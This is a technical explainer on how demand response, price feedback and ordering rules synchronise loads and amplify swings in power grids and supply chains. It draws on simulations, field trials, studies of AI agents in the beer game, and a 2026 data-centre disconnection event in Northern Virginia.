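Suppose 10,000 homes each draw 2 kW with probability 0.1 and otherwise draw nothing. Their mean total demand is 2,000 kW whether or not they act together, but the total varies much more if they do. One home's demand has a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.6 kW. If the homes act independently, most of the ups and downs cancel, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of homes, to 0.6 × √10,000, or 60 kW. If all the homes switch on and off together, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is 0.6 × 10,000, or 6,000 kW.

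| | All independent | One home in ten follows a shared signal | All follow the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean load | 2,000 kW | 2,000 kW | 2,000 kW |
| Standard deviation | 60 kW | about 603 kW | 6,000 kW |
| Typical load while the signal is on | 2,000 kW | 3,800 kW | 20,000 kW |

A cable with a limit of 3,000 kW would practically never overload in the independent case, because the limit is almost 17 standard deviations above the mean load. With full synchronisation, the load would be more than six times the limit for a tenth of the time. The middle column matters most in practice because it shows that a minority of responsive homes is enough to change how the total load behaves. Each home uses the same amount of electricity in every column, so the change would not show up in individual homes' bills or annual consumption.

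Measurements of ordinary car charging show how much grids rely on this cancelling. In *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices*, Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues (2026) use records from 139 electric cars in Sweden. Each car's charging peaked at 7.1 kW on average, but their combined charging peaked at only 1.17 kW per car, because the owners plugged in at different times and needed different amounts of energy.

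### Peaks in the simulated total

Han and colleagues send the same price signal to many of their battery homes. Each home has its own randomly varying demand, averaging 0.5 kW. Without batteries, the total load follows a narrow normal distribution around 0.5 kW per home and never exceeds twice the average in the simulations.

With batteries, the distribution is bathtub-shaped, high at both ends and low in the middle. The total is often near zero, when every home is running from its battery, and often near its maximum, when every home is charging. For a 2 kW charging rate, that maximum is about 2.5 kW per home, five times the average. Ten thousand such homes would use 5,000 kW on average and 25,000 kW at the peak. The paper's introduction calls such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that values far beyond the usual range are fairly common. The simulated distribution has a fixed upper limit,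 since no battery can charge faster than its rated power, but its peaks are severe because they are frequent. If the homes always drew either nothing or 2.5 kW each, they would have to draw 2.5 kW a fifth of the time to meet their average demand.

The worst peaks in demand tend to follow a long period of high prices. By then, batteries that once held different amounts of charge are all nearly empty, and every home will accept a high price to recharge. When the market price drops, every home starts charging. That price need not be especially low, so demand response can create a peak in load while electricity is still scarce.

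Loads above twice the average are possible only once battery capacity passes a threshold, and larger batteries then make these peaks higher but less frequent. This is because a home that averages 0.5 kW cannot exceed twice that until its battery charges at more than 0.5 kW, and a home that charges faster needs fewer hours to buy the same energy. Han and colleagues also vary how quickly the price changes. When it changes slowly, the batteries run out before an expensive period ends and the homes have to buy anyway. Extreme peaks become rarer, but the homes also save less.

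### Differences between homes and the use of forecasts

Han and colleagues give every home the same battery and settings, which exaggerates how abruptly total demand responds to price. If 10,000 identical controllers with 2 kW batteries all charge only when the price is 35 cents or less, total charging jumps from zero to 20,000 kW as the price falls past that point. An operator who wants 5,000 kW cannot get it at any price. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, describes the same difficulty for identical home batteries that face a published price, since they all charge in whichever hour is slightly cheaper.

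Varied settings make the response more gradual. If acceptable prices are spread evenly between 30 and 40 cents, each one-cent fall within that range starts another 2,000 kW of charging, and a price of 37.5 cents brings the desired 5,000 kW. The operator has to know the spread to choose that price. Varied settings also do not help against a large change, since a fall from 41 cents to 29 still starts every battery in the same hour.

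More realistic simulations give similar results. Perotti and colleagues combine the driving records with measured electricity use from 1,000 houses of varying size, heating and consumption, and apply the results to synthetic local grids that represent 5.1 million Swedish customers. If every private car is electric and every house with a car charges as cheaply as possible under hourly market prices, peak load more than doubles at four in five transformers. Overloaded transformers then serve 42 per cent of customers, compared with 0.5 per cent when the cars charge as their owners did in the records. Part of this gap comes from charging power, which is 11 kW in the optimised case and averages 4.7 kW in the records. But the records already show a mild version of the effect. Owners with hourly electricity contracts did 59 per cent of their home charging between ten in the evening and six in the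 morning, compared with 40 per cent for other owners, and concentrated it between midnight and three.

The controllers in the battery model also make no forecasts. Forecasting the price alone makes crowding worse, because it directs every device to the same cheapest hour. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulates 100 German households, half of which have a car that charges, and feeds power back, according to the hourly price. The controllers know future prices and trips exactly. The local peak, measured as the average load in the highest one per cent of hours and adjusted for the cars' extra consumption, rises by 260 per cent with a month's forecast and 259 per cent with a day's. Both results take the price as fixed. If charging across the country pushes the price up, the local peak rises by only 5 per cent.

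Other changes to the fixed-price model have more effect than the forecast horizon:

| Change to the model | Rise in the local peak |
|---|---|
| None | 260% |
| Cars charge but never feed power back | 119% |
| Each car plugs in on only three days a week | 93% |
| Charging power halved to 5.5 kW | 102% |
| Charging power doubled to 22 kW | 549% |

The plug-in result suggests that variety among devices helps most when it limits which of them are available at a given moment. Differences in trips and houses do little to spread out charging if every car is plugged in at home during the cheapest hour.

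### Rebound after a command

A command to switch off can also synchronise devices, and the problem arises when the command ends. Müller and Jansen (2018), in *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems*, ran more than 70 tests on inhabited buildings with heat pumps on the Danish island of Bornholm. Their control system could stop a heat pump and later permit it to run again, but it could not force one to start. After the release, each pump's own thermostat determined whether it ran.

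Normally only some of the pumps run at any moment. During an hour's interruption, however, every house cools. Those that fall below the bottom of their temperature range all switch on when the command ends. Müller and Jansen estimate the expected extra load from one house as

T × r × (1 − d) × P

where T is the length of the interruption, r is the fraction of the temperature range that the house loses per hour, d is the fraction of time the pump normally runs and P is its power. Consider a 3 kW pump that normally runs 40 per cent of the time, in a house that takes two hours to cool through its range. After an hour's interruption, the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 3, or 0.9 kW of rebound. In very cold weather the rebound almost disappears, because the pumps run nearly all the time anyway and have little extra load to add. It is also small in warm weather, when few houses cool enough to need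 heat. The largest expected rebound lies in between, at outdoor temperatures of 11 to 16 °C.

One test stopped the pumps in 141 buildings at ten in the evening and released them together an hour later. Compared with a group of buildings that received no command, the load fell by 159.1 kW on average and then rebounded to a peak of 128.1 kW above normal. Across the tests, the median prediction error was 6.7 per cent for the average reduction and 22.9 per cent for the peak rebound, which depends heavily on how close together the pumps restart.

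Müller and Jansen then compared two ways of ending a one-hour interruption in the same 74 buildings. Releasing all the pumps at noon produced a rebound of 64.8 kW. Spreading the releases over up to 45 minutes kept the rebound below 32.6 kW. Each house had a limit on how long its pump could stay off, based on how fast the house lost heat, and the system released the pump at that limit or after the extra 45 minutes, whichever came first. The houses differed widely, so their release times were well spread out, but these differences had not prevented the rebound when the system released all the pumps at once.

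The halving comes from one pair of tests on one island, so it does not establish a general rule. The method also made some residents wait up to 45 minutes longer for heat, and the researchers had to estimate each building's thermal behaviour from electricity readings taken every five minutes.

### Measured peaks under time-varying tariffs

Cars and home batteries on commercial tariffs show the same pattern without any command. Hirth's battery paper cites a randomised trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026), which covered 708 battery installations in low-income British households. Their electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. With batteries, the average household drew the most from the grid at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent more than at its evening peak before installation. Electricity cost the same throughout the cheap period, so the owners gained nothing by starting to charge at the same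 time.

Hirth's review of car charging covers six studies based on field trials or meter data, five of which report new peaks. In a randomised trial with 202 car owners in Alberta in 2023, Bailey and colleagues paid participants an extra 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to charge off-peak. The researchers assigned the cars in groups of ten to imaginary transformers with limits of 12 to 24 kW. The payments more than doubled the number of times that charging exceeded those limits. Violations halved when the organisers managed the charging themselves. Because the trial measured real charging, it is stronger evidence than a simulation of ideal owners.

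Observational data fit the trial results. Becker and colleagues studied more than 42,000 smart meters in Flanders and found that in winter, load on local lines with many fast home chargers peaked between 10 pm and 1 am, which they attribute to the night tariff. In Denmark, Brylle and colleagues found that 76 per cent of overload events occurred in the night hours when prices were low, with loads up to 50 per cent above the transformer's rating. The Danish data cover several years at industrial sites but only one week at a residential substation, so they cannot show how common the problem is on residential streets.

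The exception is a trial at public charging stations in Utrecht, where Brinkel and colleagues found that the share of time transformers were congested fell from 1.6 to 1.3 per cent. The station operator followed market prices but also paid a network charge that depended on each transformer's load, so the signal, unlike a national price, contained information about the equipment at risk. The trial's designers capped the cheapest tiers of that charge to prevent a delayed peak.

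### Random delays

The simplest remedy is for each device to wait a random time before it responds. In Britain, the *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* make this compulsory for home and workplace chargers. By default, a charger must wait a random period of up to 10 minutes. It must also be capable of random delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be adjustable over a communications network.

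A random delay of up to ten minutes slows the rise in load but usually doesn't lower the peak. The cars in the Swedish records drew about 2,250 kWh a year at home, or 6.2 kWh a day, which takes about 34 minutes to charge at 11 kW. If 100 such cars start together, they draw 1,100 kW. With random delays of up to ten minutes, the load still reaches 1,100 kW, but over ten minutes. Even with the 30-minute maximum delay, all the cars are charging at the same time for a few minutes. Spreading the starts over two hours would cut the peak to about 310 kW, and staggering the charging evenly over six hours would cut it to about 100 kW.

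The British default therefore does little for the street transformer. It helps the wider grid, where a sudden step in demand disturbs the frequency. If 100,000 chargers of 11 kW start in the same second, demand jumps by 1,100 MW. Spread over ten minutes, the same rise is less than 2 MW per second.

The UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would replace the 2021 rules and, from 31 December 2027, extend the random delay to smart heat pumps, storage heaters and home batteries. The default delay would stay at ten minutes, and devices would still have to be capable of a thirty-minute delay. A user could cancel the delay, but it would return the next time the device was used. The draft also requires chargers and batteries to have default operating hours outside the peak periods, the last of which ends at 10 pm on weekdays. If manufacturers choose defaults that begin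 at 10 pm, the factory setting becomes a shared signal, and the random delay has to spread out the start times. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* consultation on the draft closed on 5 February 2026. In August, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) response on licensing still referred to the appliance rules as a future requirement.

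Under the draft, the random delay would not apply while a load controller (a company that adjusts many customers' devices remotely) is directly controlling an appliance. This exemption is reasonable because a service that must respond within seconds cannot wait ten minutes, but the company must then either spread the responses itself or synchronise them deliberately. Under the department's plans, such companies can apply for a licence from March 2027 and will need one from March 2028, unless they are exempt. Separate cyber-security rules will cover those that control at least 300 megawatts, according to the UK government's *Large load controllers* factsheet. About 27,000 chargers of 11 kW would reach that threshold.

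Delays inconvenience most users slightly and some users more. Half an hour is a sixth of a three-hour cheap period, and a driver who needs the car soon may need that charging time. Citizens Advice, a British consumer charity, warned the government about people who need predictable warmth or cannot easily change their routines. It also asked for clear explanations of how the delay and the override work. An override protects these users, but if most people use it, the devices start together again.

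### Varied settings and limits for each home

Electricity companies can spread out demand by giving customers different settings. In a South Australian simulation that Hirth reviews, 34 of 56 transformers overloaded when every home had an electric car and all charged from the start of the same cheap period, compared with five under a flat tariff. Staggering the start of the cheap period between customers avoided the overloads. Customers' own choices can have a similar effect. When households in a German simulation chose freely between tariffs, the mixture kept the highest load on the local grid below its earlier level, although the number of overload hours still rose from 2 to 111 a year. However, staggering gives some customers a later or less convenient cheap period. Under an hourly market price, some would also miss the cheapest hour, so the supplier needs to compensate them or rotate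 the order.

A limit or fee on each home's own peak slows charging but leaves it in the same hours. When Perotti and colleagues add a monthly fee based on each household's highest power use, the share of customers served by an overloaded transformer falls from 42 per cent to 6.9 per cent, still far above the 0.5 per cent under recorded charging. The fee brings the peak below that of recorded charging only where very few customers share a transformer.

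In a Dutch trial of 600 households by Van Montfoort and colleagues, a fee on consumption above 5 kW at any hour had no effect on the combined load of groups of ten homes. When the fee applied only between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m., charging moved to after 2 a.m., but the homes' individual peaks did not fall. This shift caused new overloads that outweighed the relief during the fee hours.

A strict cap on each home could guarantee that the total stays within bounds, but the homes would lose the benefit of sharing capacity. Hirth's 100 households together draw about 143 kW in their busiest hours before the price-responsive cars are added. Guaranteeing that total with equal caps would limit each home to 1.43 kW, but individual homes need between 3.5 and 17.7 kW in their peak hour of the year. Caps of 5 kW would accommodate most of those needs, but the homes could still draw 500 kW together. Perotti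 and colleagues suggest charging a group of households for their combined peak instead. This gives the households an incentive to limit the combined load that overloads the transformer, but someone must measure that load and decide which home must use less.

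## Delayed feedback in electricity markets and supply chains

An outside price can synchronise devices even if they have no effect on it. In a real market, their response also changes the next price. This feedback can stabilise a system, but it often relies on old information. By the time an operator has measured how much a high price reduced demand and has calculated a new price, conditions have changed and the correction may be too large. Companies in a supply chain face the same problem when they order goods to fix a shortage and receive them weeks later.

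### A price loop

Suppose a town's electricity price changes once an hour. At a price of p cents per kilowatt-hour, customers use

d = a − b·p

megawatts, so b is the demand that disappears for each extra cent. The supplier measures d and sets the next hour's price:

next p = c + m·d

Higher demand brings more expensive generators into use, so each extra megawatt raises the price by m cents. At one price, the equilibrium, both equations hold and the price stays the same. If the price is x cents above equilibrium, demand is b·x megawatts below its equilibrium level, and the next price is m·b·x cents below equilibrium. Each round therefore multiplies the deviation by −m·b.

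Let c be 10 and m be 0.5. If customers use 70 − p megawatts, m·b is 0.5, and the price balances at 30 cents with demand at 40 megawatts. Once more homes have automatic controllers, customers might use 112 − 2.4p megawatts instead. The balance is still at 30 cents and 40 megawatts, but m·b is now 1.2. In both cases, a disturbance lifts the price to 34 cents:

| Hour | Price if m·b = 0.5 | Price if m·b = 1.2 |
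|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| 2 | 31.0 | 35.8 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 30.3 | 38.3 |
| 5 | 29.9 | 20.0 |

When m·b is 0.5, the swings halve every hour. When it is 1.2, they grow by a fifth every hour, and after ten hours the price would reach about 55 cents, where the formula gives negative demand. Real swings stop growing before that, once every flexible device is either on or off, but they can continue at the size they have reached.

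Each price correctly reflects the cost of the demand just measured, and each customer responds sensibly to it, but the supplier wrongly assumes that demand will stay the same after the price changes. A supplier who knew b could go straight to 30 cents. A supplier who doesn't know b can move the price only halfway to the calculated value each hour, which changes the multiplier from −1.2 to −0.1 and makes the swings vanish almost at once. In a town where few customers respond to the price, moving halfway only slows the reaction to a real shortage.

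The instability depends on the delay. In Hirth's simulation of car charging, where the controllers knew all future prices in advance, price feedback nearly removed the new local peak. A supplier who notices the swings can freeze the price, so an unstable loop is not in itself a loss of controllability. Controllability is lost if the swings overload equipment before anyone freezes the price, or if nobody has the authority to freeze it.

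### Relative price elasticity

Supply and demand curves are rarely straight lines, and *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses the feedback loop for curves of many shapes. In its model, a grid operator knows what each generator charges but not how much customers value electricity. The operator forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price customers pay at the cost of the last unit of supply. Most American real-time markets repeat this kind of calculation every five minutes, though households usually don't pay the resulting price.

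The stability condition depends on *price elasticity*, the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by one per cent. *Relative price elasticity* is the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign, divided by the elasticity of supply. At the balance point, this ratio equals m·b. In the town with m·b at 0.5, a one per cent rise from 30 cents cuts demand by 0.75 per cent and raises the amount generators would supply by 1.5 per cent, so the ratio is 0.5. With more controllers, the same rise cuts demand by 1.8 per cent, and the ratio is 1.2.

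Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the price settles from any starting point if the ratio's largest value over all prices is below one. They also say in their introduction that the market eventually becomes unstable as the ratio exceeds one, but the theorem does not establish this. In one of their examples, the largest ratio is 2 and the market is still stable, because some demand does not respond to price at all. They prove stability in that case with a modified definition of elasticity that gives a ratio below one.

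A stable market can still be volatile. The paper's upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), where θ is the largest ratio. This limit is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5, and fifty times as high at 0.99. In the linear loop, if an independent random disturbance hits the price every hour, the average squared change in price from one hour to the next is likewise proportional to 1/(1 − m·b).

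More automated demand response can therefore make a market more volatile. Controllers and batteries let customers shift more consumption for a given change in price, which raises the elasticity of demand, while the generators stay the same. The first few flexible customers add little volatility because everyone else's demand is still fixed.

Roozbehani and colleagues simulate this dilution over 24 hours in two markets, each with average demand of about 4 gigawatts. Real-time pricing makes volatility 51 times as high in the first market, which has only about 0.3 gigawatts of fixed demand, and 2.3 times as high in the second, which has about 2.8 gigawatts. The markets also have different cost curves, but in both the ratio would be 2 for the flexible customers alone. Fixed demand lowers the ratio at average load to roughly 1.85 in the first market and 0.6 in the second.

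Better forecasting only partly stabilizes the market. When the simulated operator used a weighted combination of past demand, the market could recover from small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but above about 1.05 it did not recover from every starting point. The model omits limits on how fast customers can change their consumption, which would steady the market. It also omits wind and solar power, whose variations may make responsive demand worth some extra volatility.

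Prices set a day ahead have a longer delay. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) simulates suppliers that forecast tomorrow's demand from past days and buy power accordingly. The market publishes hourly prices based on those forecasts, and flexible customers move their consumption to the cheap hours, which makes the forecasts wrong. Suppliers have to correct the difference in a more expensive balancing market. The system can handle a few flexible customers and may even benefit from them, but total costs rise as their number grows. Each supplier spreads its balancing costs equally over all its customers, so flexible customers do not pay the full cost of their shifting.

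As a remedy, Kühnlenz and colleagues let suppliers offer the market several alternative daily profiles, and the market picks one. The forecast then includes the flexibility, but the supplier must be able to make its customers' devices follow the chosen profile. European power exchanges already sell products with such alternative profiles.

### Air conditioners that bid for power

A market can also ask devices for their intentions before it sets the price. Under *transactive control*, each device submits a bid for power and a coordinator sets a price at which total demand fits the local wires. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulate 1,000 air conditioners on one feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood. The market repeats four steps every five minutes:

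1. Each air conditioner bids according to its room's temperature. A warmer room means a higher bid, within a range of $10 to $50 per megawatt-hour.
2. The coordinator adds up the power that the devices would buy at a base price from the wider grid.
3. If the total exceeds the feeder limit, the coordinator raises the price until enough bids drop out.
4. Devices that bid at least the final price may run, and their thermostats decide whether they do.

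The air conditioners could together draw 5,600 kW, and the feeder limit is 70 per cent of that, or 3,920 kW. The base price is $42 for six hours, then $20 for six hours, then $9. At $42 few bids succeed, so the rooms warm up, and after about 200 minutes their temperatures, which started far apart, are close together. When the price falls to $20, almost every air conditioner would run at that price. The coordinator raises the price to protect the feeder, and demand eventually settles at a steady level.

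Problems start at a price of $9, which is below the usual range of bids. The price then limits devices only when the feeder is full. Large groups of devices cool their rooms to the bottom of the temperature range, then switch off and come back on together. As a result, total demand swings widely and repeatedly reaches the feeder limit. The limit still protects the feeder, but generators elsewhere have to adjust their output to match the swings.

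Giving the rooms different target temperatures hardly helps, because each bid depends on how far the room is from its own target. Gentler price changes can also cause problems. When the base price moves between $20 and $30, many similar bids are close to it, so a small change switches a large group on or off. When the base price alternates between $14 and $24, groups take turns cooling. As one group cools, its bids fall and it drops out, while another group warms up and outbids it.

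A simplified loop in Nazir and Hiskens (2018), *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination*, shows which homes cause instability. Each round multiplies a deviation in power use by

α = a − γβK

where a is the fraction of stored energy (here, coolness) that remains after one round, γ is how much a running device adds, β is how steeply its bid falls as the store fills, and K is how strongly the bid affects its chance of running. One set of values gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 50 × 0.02 = 0.8, and deviations fade. Another gives 0.7 − 0.25 × 150 × 0.05 = −1.175, and they grow by 17.5 per cent a round. The unstable case represents poorly insulated houses with powerful air conditioners and steep bids.

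The 2018 paper also proposes a cure. Instead of accepting the base price as given, the operator predicts how devices will move between bands of temperature and bid price over the next two or three hours, and chooses prices that minimise the cost of supply. To prevent synchronisation, the operator can cap the share of devices in any one band or add a penalty for crowding. The simulations cover 1,473 homes in Austin, Texas, with an 8 MW feeder limit:

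| Measure against crowding | Largest share in one band | Average price per MWh | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, two-hour plan | 41% | $34.1 | 5.2 MW |
| 25% cap, two-hour plan | 25% | $47.0 | 8.0 MW |
| None, three-hour plan | 39% | $33.7 | 5.2 MW |
| Penalty, three-hour plan | 16% | $40.4 | 8.0 MW |
| Cap and penalty, simplified three-hour plan | 25% | $33.4 | 5.2 MW |

With the two-hour plan, the cap nearly triples average air-conditioning demand, from 1.30 to 3.87 MW. The simplified plan avoids this increase by assuming that the operator can switch on part of a band. But a broadcast price switches on the whole band, so demand differs from the plan by 3.2 per cent of feeder capacity instead of 0.8. Tightening the cap to 15 per cent raises this difference to 7.9 per cent. All versions also need regular reports from the devices and a good model of how they behave, which the original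 auction did not require.

### The bullwhip effect

In a supply chain, orders travel from the shop towards the factory and goods come back after a delay. The *bullwhip effect* is the growth of order swings along the way. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated its minimum size when companies follow a common textbook rule. Each week, a company orders enough to bring its stock, including goods already on order, up to a target. The target covers forecast demand over the lead time of L weeks, and the forecast is the average of the last p weeks. If customer demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of the company's orders is at least

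1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

times the variance of customer demand.

The formula follows from the rule that a company orders what it has just sold plus any change in its target. Each week the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between them. The order therefore equals (1 + L/p) times the newest figure minus L/p times the oldest. Because the two figures are independent, the order's variance is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times that of demand, which expands to the expression above. This expression is a lower bound because companies often recalculate their safety stock too, which adds variation.

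With a lead time of four weeks and an eight-week average, the factor is 1 + 1 + 0.5, or 2.5. If three companies in a row each receive only their neighbour's orders, the bound is 2.5³, or about 15.6. The actual figure under this rule is higher, about 24, because the orders each company passes on are no longer independent. If all three companies base their forecasts on customer demand, their lead times add up to 12 weeks, which gives 1 + 3 + 4.5, or 8.5.

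A single unusual week shows why sharing helps. Suppose customers buy eight extra units in one week:

| | First company's order | Second company's order | Third company's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each receives only its neighbour's orders | +12 | +18 | +27 |
| All receive customer demand | +12 | +16 | +20 |

The eight units raise the first company's average by one and its four-week target by four, so it orders 12 extra. If the companies don't share customer demand data, the second treats all 12 as new demand and raises its own order by half, to 18, and the third does the same. If they do share it, all three know average customer demand has risen by one, and each adds four units for its own lead time.

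With sharing, the effect adds up from company to company instead of multiplying, but every company still has to cover its own delay without knowing whether the extra demand will last. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that sharing demand information reduces the effect without eliminating it. Averaging demand over a longer period also reduces it. With a 40-week average, the factor per company falls to 1.22 and the bound for three companies to about 1.8, but the companies would then need most of a year to adjust fully to a lasting change in demand.

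These swings grow from one company to the next, whereas swings in the price loop grow over time. Even if a supply chain passes every stability test, the orders reaching its factory can vary far more than customer demand.

### The beer game

People make the effect worse. John Sterman measured this in 1989 with the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order or brew, and pays a charge for holding stock and a higher one for unfilled orders. In the standard version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

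Sterman found that players did not fully count beer they had ordered but not yet received. A player who is ten cases short, with a three-week delay, may order ten extra cases every week until the first ones arrive, and end up with thirty. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later told players how customer demand would vary and removed other common causes of the effect, such as price changes and orders in fixed batches. The effect remained. Croson and Donohue traced it partly to the same neglect of goods on order, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). Showing players one another's stock reduced the effect but did not end it, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeats that comparison with language models.

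### AI agents in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, give each of the four roles to an AI agent. In the basic version, each agent knows its own stock, unfilled orders and latest incoming order, and receives nothing from the other agents except orders and goods. The benchmark is a set of student teams:

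| Who placed the orders | Average cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 |
| Qwen-3 4B with shared demand and a spending cap | 652 |

The paper's headline figure, a cost reduction of up to 80 per cent compared with people, depends on a few student teams with very high costs. The median team spent 1,735, less than GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick without help, and the best team's 695.5 was lower than the basic result for Qwen (labelled Qwen2.5 3B in the paper's detailed results). The best AI configuration cost about 62 per cent less than the median team.

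Costs also varied widely between runs with identical customer demand. Over 25 weeks, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst of its 30 runs. Long and colleagues use the term *agent bullwhip* for the way the spread between repeated runs grows from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. It persisted with Qwen when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so it came from the agents' own decisions. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 samples for each order did not remove it, which suggests that the agents lacked a sound ordering rule.

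The mathematics resembles that of the ordinary bullwhip effect. An agent's random error enters the chain as an order, and the companies further up amplify it as they would a change in customer demand. In the paper's linear model, if every company has a two-week lead time and gives the newest order one-fifth of the weight in its forecast, each company multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by 2.6. If all four agents make errors of the same size in setting their target stock, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 56 times that of one agent's errors.

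Long and colleagues tested a cap on spending and additional training as remedies for Qwen in the 25-week game:

| Version of Qwen | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| With a spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained on all four roles together | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The cap, which limited agents' spending to twice total customer demand, works by preventing panic orders. A real company would have to estimate that demand in advance. Joint training used one model for all four roles, though each copy acted only on local information once deployed. When each role had a separate model trained on its own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training.

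The paper attributes this difference partly to using system-wide costs in joint training. However, the joint training that produced its reported results rewarded each decision based on that role's own later costs. The benefit may therefore come mainly from pooling experience across the roles, and independent companies might be able to do that without revealing all their costs.

#### Shared information and warnings

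In the same experiments, telling every agent the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini greatly, but more advanced models did worse with these additions than with current demand alone. Information about stock and goods on order often worsened the swings.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the opposite for stock information. They ran each configuration of DeepSeek and GPT agents 32 times, with customer demand drawn from a known uniform distribution from 0 to 8. Sharing stock levels and unfilled orders lowered the median order variance in all four single-model teams, for example from 18.7 to 11.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9 to 11.9 for GPT-5. Much of the amplification remained, since customer demand has a variance of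 6.7. The two papers use different models and demand patterns, and neither establishes which kind of information helps AI agents in general.

A shared warning can even do harm. Joo and colleagues add a port between the factory and the importer, and a typhoon with a 50 per cent chance of closing the port for three days. A closure would cost the importer about 12 units, so the expected loss is about six. In some runs, all four companies receive a warning six days before the possible closure and an update four days later. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer has only two days to build up stock.

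After a warning that gave accurate odds of a port closure, the AI agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a simple rule that covers the expected loss. The companies did not divide the response among themselves. Most agents also built up extra stock at the two companies nearest the customer, although neither receives its goods directly from the port. Average costs rose in the chains of all four models tested, significantly for two of them, whereas the same warning cut costs under the best conventional rule. The warning did not measurably reduce the AI chains' costs even when the port did close.

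#### Amplification without AI, and results that change on a rerun

AI agents are not needed for such swings. Most recorded grid failures likewise involved simple automatic devices and not AI. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, compares small AI models with fixed rules in a four-company chain over 12 periods, and measures each company's order variance as a multiple of customer demand variance:

| Who placed the orders, no disruption | Retailer | Supplier at the far end |
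|---|---|---|
| Rule: order exactly what was sold | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rule: textbook target stock | 5.8 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 |

DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna often ordered nothing for several periods and then placed large orders, although the game had no fixed cost per order. The agents could also post messages on a public board, most of which gave their own orders, stock or forecasts. Amar did not run the game without the board, so the experiment cannot show how much the messages reduced the swings. The swings had little effect on customers, since every model met at least 94 per cent of their demand in every game.

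When Amar reran the games with the same customer demand and settings, one of GPT-6 Luna's results for the far-end supplier changed from 8 to 134. Three games per condition are therefore too few to rank the models or to measure how each responds to a disruption. Technical failures also distorted the first round. DeepSeek returned no usable answer in 22 of its 288 decisions, and the software recorded each of these as an order of zero. The supplier could not tell them from real decisions to order nothing.

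## Automatic disconnection and cascading failure

Price loops and ordering rules go wrong over hours or weeks, but protective equipment acts within a fraction of a second. A relay that measures a dangerous current, voltage or frequency disconnects the equipment behind it. This protection is needed because an overloaded line can sag into a tree, and a server can crash when its supply dips. But each disconnection also changes conditions for the equipment that stays on the grid. Losing a generator leaves the grid short of power, and losing a large customer pushes frequency and voltage up. The network is in danger when many devices disconnect at once for the same reason, or when each disconnection triggers the next.

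### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. Dominion Energy owns the local power lines, and PJM Interconnection runs the wider grid across 13 states and the District of Columbia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the two companies' preliminary findings about a morning when nearly 4,000 MW of data-centre demand left the grid.

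At 07:56 a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled free of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Relays cleared the resulting short circuit within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then reconnected the line to test whether the fault had passed, as faults on overhead lines often do. This one was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage. Dominion's log gives the sequence:

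| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line opens, reconnects at once and opens again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | New attempts from each end fail |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The last attempts fail and the line stays out of service |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves, and a capacitor bank disconnects |
| 07:57:54 and 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
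| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two reactors come into service |

The data centres had switched to their own batteries and generators, so the power lines carried less current and lost less voltage along their length. Capacitor banks that support the voltage under heavy load also continued to raise it. According to PJM, the high voltage after the first wave caused the second wave of data centres to disconnect.

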